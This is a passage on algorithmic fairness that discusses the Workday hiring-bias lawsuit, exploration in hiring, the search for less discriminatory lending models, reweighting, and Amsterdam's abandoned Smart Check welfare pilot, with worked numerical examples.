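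The European Union's AI Act will require more evidence from organisations that build or use high-risk systems. Liu and colleagues list technical documentation, automatic logs and appropriate accuracy among its requirements. But an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. Once the duty on accuracy applies, selective labels could still weaken it, because a company might report accuracy only for the people it accepted.

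US employment law gives people a reason to audit a score, because they can use the results in court. A selection procedure that disproportionately excludes a protected group is unlawful unless the employer shows that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, it is unlawful if another practice would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory impact. A rejected applicant would therefore want an audit to measure the gap between groups and look for a model that works as well with a smaller gap.

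*Mobley v. Workday* is testing how such claims apply to a company that supplies hiring software to many employers. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

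In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The claims include disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday had argued that California's civil rights laws didn't apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge called this argument "odd" for a company based in the state, and said it would seem to expose Workday to the laws of every other state and country instead.

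The June ruling doesn't decide whether the software discriminates. But plaintiffs whose claims survive this stage can usually demand internal documents and data, which would give Mobley's experts a way to examine a score the company would otherwise not have to show them.

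## Correcting learned trade-offs

If Mobley's experts find a gap in Workday's scores, they will still have to show what the company could have done differently. The right correction depends on the problem. Changing the label helps when a score predicts the wrong thing, subtracting conditional disparities helps when features reflect unequal treatment, and reweighting patrol data helps when police look mainly in some places. An employer can't use any of these methods to learn how well the people it never interviewed would have done the job.

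### Interviewing people in order to learn

An employer can find that out only by interviewing some applicants its model would pass over. Selecting people because the organisation knows little about cases like theirs is called exploration. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested it on 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. The company's recruiters rejected 95 per cent of applicants on the application alone, and only a tenth of interviews led to a hire.

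The researchers compared an ordinary model, which picks the applicants most likely to be hired if interviewed, with one that adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty of the prediction

The result is roughly the most optimistic estimate that the data allow, so the method is called an upper confidence bound.

Suppose the company has interviewed 500 people with records like Ann's and hired 150 of them, or 30 per cent. It has interviewed only 28 people with records like Ben's and hired 7, or 25 per cent. The ordinary model picks Ann. A simple measure of the uncertainty in a rate p based on n interviews is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives

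- Ann: 0.30 + 1.96 × 0.020 = 0.34
- Ben: 0.25 + 1.96 × 0.082 = 0.41

The exploring model therefore picks Ben. If people like him really do succeed 25 per cent of the time, about 60 more interviews will bring their score down to Ann's, at a cost of about three hires. If their true rate is 40 per cent, the company will gain ten hires for every hundred later interviews that it gives to people like Ben instead of people like Ann. The ordinary model might never find out. (The study's own formula gives the largest bonuses to applicants whose whole record is unusual among past interviewees.)

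The researchers first trained both models on interviews held in 2016 and 2017. The models then selected from the applicants of 2018 and 2019, and the researchers retrained them after every hundred applications.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Hired after interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Ordinary model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

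The last column needs careful reading because the company never interviewed many of the people the models chose. Li and colleagues estimated their outcomes from those of interviewed applicants with similar records. If recruiters had interviewed one in ten applicants with a certain record, each interviewed applicant's result counted for ten applicants.

This fails if recruiters noticed something good about the applicant they picked that isn't in the data. But they never met applicants at this stage and had little information that the models lacked. The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and those chosen by strict recruiters did no better at interview than those chosen by lenient ones. If recruiters had been spotting strengths missing from the data, the strict recruiters' choices should have done better.

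Two other checks supported the finding that the models chose applicants better than the recruiters did. Among people the company had interviewed, those the recruiters would have favoured were no more likely to be hired than the rest. Among borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they drew a lenient recruiter, those with high exploring scores were more likely to be hired and more likely to be Black or Hispanic.

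The study is good evidence that the recruiters were passing over talented candidates, but it was not a live trial. The models could learn only from people the recruiters had also interviewed.

Exploration can't repair a bad label either. Here, the label was whether the company made an offer and the applicant accepted it. If the company's managers undervalued Black candidates at interview, more interviews would train the model to predict more rejections. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for too few employees to determine whether this happened.

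The exploration bonus goes to unusual records, whoever has them, and is not aimed at diversity. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the model, the Black and Hispanic share of interviews fell to 14 per cent, and the Asian share rose from 43 to 63 per cent. In simulations where the quality of minority applicants fell, the exploring model drastically cut their interviews once it had detected the change.

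A quota guarantees representation, but in this study it lowered the share of selected applicants who were likely to be hired. The researchers made the ordinary model's choices match the mix of applicants within each batch of a hundred, and only about 10 per cent of those it chose were likely to be hired. They attribute this to the small batches, which forced the model to pick about one Black or Hispanic applicant each time, however strong or weak that batch was. A quota applied over a whole year would presumably reduce the share less.

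### Who pays for exploration

In hiring, the employer bears most of the loss from exploration. The exploring model's yield was 5 percentage points below the ordinary model's, or about 114 fewer hires over the 2,275 interviews of 2018 and 2019. Some applicants lost out too, because the number of interviews was fixed. Asian applicants' share of interviews fell from 57 per cent under the recruiters to 43 per cent under the exploring model.

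The people chosen for exploration gain an interview and lose little if it goes badly. An exploratory loan carries more risk for the person chosen, because a borrower who defaults may end up with a worse credit record. In a fraud investigation or a police search, being chosen is itself harmful. A bonus for unusual records would send investigators to the households the authority knew least about, which could well belong to small minorities. Random selection, as in the tax audits described earlier, at least spreads that burden evenly.

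### Equally accurate models

A developer can also keep the data and the label and look for a different model. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) explains that this can work because models that make the same number of errors can make them about different people.

Suppose a lender has 50 applicants in each of two groups, and 30 in group A and 20 in group B would repay. One model wrongly refuses 10 good borrowers in group B and makes no other mistakes, so it approves 60 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B. Another model wrongly refuses 10 good borrowers in group A instead, and approves 40 per cent of each group. Both are right about 90 of the 100 applicants, and neither lends to anyone who would default, so the lender earns the same from each. American lawyers would call the model with equal approval rates a less discriminatory alternative, but it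 makes as many errors as the other model, and they all fall on group A.

High accuracy limits how far a model can close the gap in approval rates. Suppose a perfect model would approve 30 of the 50 people in group A and 20 of the 50 in group B. Each error changes one group's total by one, so equal approval rates require at least ten errors, and a model that is more than 90 per cent accurate must leave some gap. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) prove a general version of this result in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* They conclude that the limit should rarely matter, because few real models are accurate enough to reach it.

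In one simple search, researchers retrained a model 100 times on random samples of the same data, picked the version with the smallest gap between groups, and tested it on new data. When they predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year, the gap shrank by 1.0 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the type of model. One type also became more useful to the firm, while another became less useful. On a smaller set of German credit records, where the gap was already tiny, the search made no clear difference.

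Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, suggest that a firm searching for a less discriminatory model should stop when the next one is likely to cost more than it is worth. If training a model costs $100 and the firm values each percentage point cut from the gap between groups at $10,000, it should stop once it expects the next model to reduce the gap by less than 0.01 percentage points. Their method puts an upper bound on that expected gain, and the firm could show this bound to a court. In their tests on credit and housing data, the gains were very small after about 60 models, and sometimes after fewer than ten.

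Retraining a model with the same features and label changes only the random parts of training. If every version predicts health spending, every version will underestimate the illness of patients who have trouble getting care. A firm that no longer gains from retraining may do better to examine its features or its label.

### How lenders search in practice

American lenders have been looking for such alternatives for years. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people who build, test, sell or regulate lending models. Most of those who described a search said their firms removed one feature at a time and retrained. This works poorly when the remaining features carry much of the same information. A few firms built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest of those that performed within 1 or 2 per cent of the best.

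That tolerance is how much performance a firm will give up for a given reduction in disparity, and firms usually settled it by argument. Some modellers would accept no loss at all. One interviewee had heard modellers call a change of 0.000001 in a measure of accuracy meaningful. Another pointed out that firms let a model's performance fall by 2.5 or even 5 per cent as it ages before they retrain it, yet refuse a similar loss to make it fairer. Executives could overrule the fair-lending team and accept the legal risk.

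One lender compared its model's predictions with each group's past default rates, and rated the model low-risk if it didn't widen the historical gap between groups. Because this check uses past default rates as the standard, it would pass a model that reproduced the effects of earlier bad treatment.

Interviewees said they did this work mainly because regulators examined it. That pressure has since weakened. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, has adopted a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't make lenders liable for policies that merely have unequal effects. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently read the act the other way, so lenders may still face private lawsuits.

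### Reweighting and constraints

Instead of hoping that a fairer model turns up, developers can train for one. One way is to change how much each past case counts. Suppose a city's records contain 100 investigations of foreign applicants for welfare, 60 of which found a problem, and 100 of Dutch applicants, 40 of which did. The city can give these weights to the cases:

| | Problem found | No problem found |
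|---|---|---|
| Foreign | 50/60 = 0.83 | 50/40 = 1.25 |
| Dutch | 50/40 = 1.25 | 50/60 = 0.83 |

Each group now has a weighted total of 50 cases with a problem and 50 without, so the model has less reason to treat features more common among foreigners as signs of a problem. Reweighting works the same way whatever caused the original difference. It removes the effect of investigators who were too hard on foreigners, but it would also remove real information if foreign applicants had made more mistakes, perhaps because the forms were in Dutch.

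A fairness constraint instead adds a penalty to the training formula:

total loss = prediction errors + λ × gap between groups

With λ at 0.1, the developer will accept one more error per hundred people to close the gap by ten percentage points. The formula makes the trade-off explicit, but the developer still has to choose λ. Training also requires each person's group, which many American lenders avoid using because they fear a court would treat it as deciding by race or sex. If the developer measures the gap only among people whom earlier deciders selected, the gap can reappear when the model scores everyone else, as it did in the stop-and-frisk study.

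### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried reweighting on Smart Check, a model meant to replace the caseworkers who decide which welfare applications need investigating. The city took more care than most governments do. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias.

According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), Amsterdam trained its welfare model on about 3,400 past investigations. Each was labeled by whether the application had been worth investigating, a judgment the city admitted was partly subjective. The model used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age.

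Lighthouse Reports obtained results for the original model that show how much depended on the measure of fairness.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with no problem | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The figures imply that about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants in these data, and 47 per cent of the Dutch, had an application that investigators considered worth pursuing. No realistic model could have equalised all the measures when the base rates were so different. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations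 evenly.

By that measure, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The city reweighted its training data by nationality, and the gap nearly disappeared. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and the model became less fair to full-time parents, a group the city hadn't tested for.

The city then ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model in a 2023 pilot. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding real problems.

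The model probably flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases were labelled worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people. A model trained on such records will overestimate risk among ordinary applicants, and a higher threshold would have helped. The reversed bias, which made the model fail a fairness test it had passed on another year's applicants, is harder to explain. Applicants or investigators' standards may have changed since the earlier test, so that the same weights now overcorrected. Chance may also have contributed, since there were so few applications.

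In November 2023 the alderman in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot, saying he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The project's manager had wanted another year of testing. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, lists the model as out of use but still describes it as fairer and more effective than the staff.

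### Putting equity in the decision rule

Amsterdam tried to make its decisions fairer by changing its predictions. *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) argues that a public body should keep its predictions as accurate as possible and put its concern for equity into the rule that turns them into decisions.

Suppose a public employer hires anyone with at least a 0.6 chance of doing a job well, and wants more staff from a disadvantaged group. If it gives a successful hire from that group a welfare weight of 1.2, it should hire members of the group whose chance p satisfies 1.2 × p ≥ 0.6, or p ≥ 0.5. The prediction model stays the same, and anyone can see and dispute the weight. Distorting the predictions instead could blur the differences between stronger and weaker candidates within the group.

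On this view, the model should use every feature that helps it predict, including group membership. The online lending platform had to leave gender out, which made women look like worse risks than they were.

The argument still holds when the label is biased. If managers' reviews are 10 points too low for everyone in the group, the employer can lower the group's threshold by 10 points, because the reviews still rank its members correctly.

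That example depends on the bias being the same for everyone. If managers mark down mothers but not other women, a single lower threshold for women will let in too many women without children and too few mothers. The employer could set a separate threshold for mothers, but only if it knew about the problem. Similarly, a lower threshold for Black patients would have brought more of them into the care-management programme, but they would still have been ranked by expected spending instead of illness. A better label would also have improved the ranking.

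The law is a more immediate obstacle. American rules against disparate treatment restrict separate thresholds by race or sex, and many lenders don't let their modellers see data on either. Rambachan and colleagues accept that such restrictions make sense when a regulator can't see how a firm decides, because a prejudiced firm could use extra features to screen people out. If firms had to disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule, the regulator could allow any predictive feature and check that nobody was applying a harsher standard to one group. In their model, this eliminates discrimination. But the model assumes that people with the same recorded features are equally productive on average in both groups, and that the regulator has far more access than the auditors in Rotterdam or the plaintiffs in the Workday case have had.

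### Asking people for the weights

Someone still has to decide that the welfare weight should be 1.2 rather than 1 or 2. In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021) propose that the people responsible state which outcomes they prefer, and that a computer then find the policy that best fits those preferences.

One example is a public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, that could pay for clients' rides to court. Missing a hearing can lead to arrest and weeks in jail. The obvious rule is to offer rides where each dollar prevents the most missed hearings. But rides cost more for people who live farther away, and the county's Vietnamese residents tend to live farther from the courthouse. With a budget of about $80,000, the rule would spend an average of $7.40 on each white client and $5.38 on each Vietnamese client, a difference that nobody chose and that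 results from where clients live.

The researchers write the value of helping a client as

(ride + c₁ × appearance) × (1 + c₂ × frequent police contact)

where each word stands for 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't. With c₁ at 4 and c₂ at 0.5, a client who gets a ride and appears in court counts for 5, or for 7.5 if they often encounter the police and are therefore more likely to be arrested for missing a hearing. The office then subtracts a penalty, λ, for each dollar by which a group's average spending differs from the overall average. If the office doesn't yet know whom rides help, it can learn by exploration.

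To find λ, the office could ask people to choose between two plans. One gets 900 of 1,000 clients to court with the $2 gap in spending, and the other gets 890 there with no gap. Someone who chooses the second thinks closing the gap is worth at least ten more missed hearings.

Answers to such questions can be unstable, and small changes in them can shift the trade-off a lot. In the chatbot case described earlier, 60 per cent of people preferred the answer with a warning, and a worked example was worth about two and a half warnings. If 55 per cent had preferred it, a worked example would have been worth five. An office can ask more than once, work out the policy for the whole range of answers, and check whether the same people get rides. If they do, the disagreement doesn't matter much in practice.

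It also matters whom the office asks, because clients, taxpayers and judges might all give different weights, and averaging their answers could hide a strong objection from the people most affected. Amsterdam consulted affected people through its Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included welfare recipients and their advocates. The council persuaded the city to use fewer features and to drop age, but when it asked the city in March 2022 to end the experiment altogether, the city went ahead anyway.

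### The case for not using a score

The Participation Council mainly argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of welfare applications are fraudulent. Screening is indeed wasteful when fraud is rare. Of 1,000 applications, about 30 would be fraudulent. A model that caught 80 per cent of those and wrongly flagged just 5 per cent of the honest applicants would flag 24 people who had committed fraud and about 48 who hadn't.

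Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that fairness between two groups doesn't guarantee fairness to smaller groups, such as migrant women or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Checking every combination of characteristics soon becomes impossible. Eight yes-or-no characteristics produce 256 combinations, and the pilot's 1,600 applications would include an average of about six people for each. De Zwart also thinks it is wrong in principle to judge people by a prediction of behaviour that nobody can really foresee. He suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied, because its mistakes would do very little harm to the people it picked.

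Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold software to a higher standard than caseworkers, whose bias nobody had tried to correct. His objection is strongest where people have to be ranked anyway, as with patients waiting for donated livers, or where a score clearly predicts better than staff do. Smart Check did not clearly outperform staff in its pilot. A city can also decide, to some extent, how many people to investigate, so it could drop the score and investigate fewer.

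Amsterdam instead went back to its caseworkers, who by its own analysis were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but has postponed it several times.
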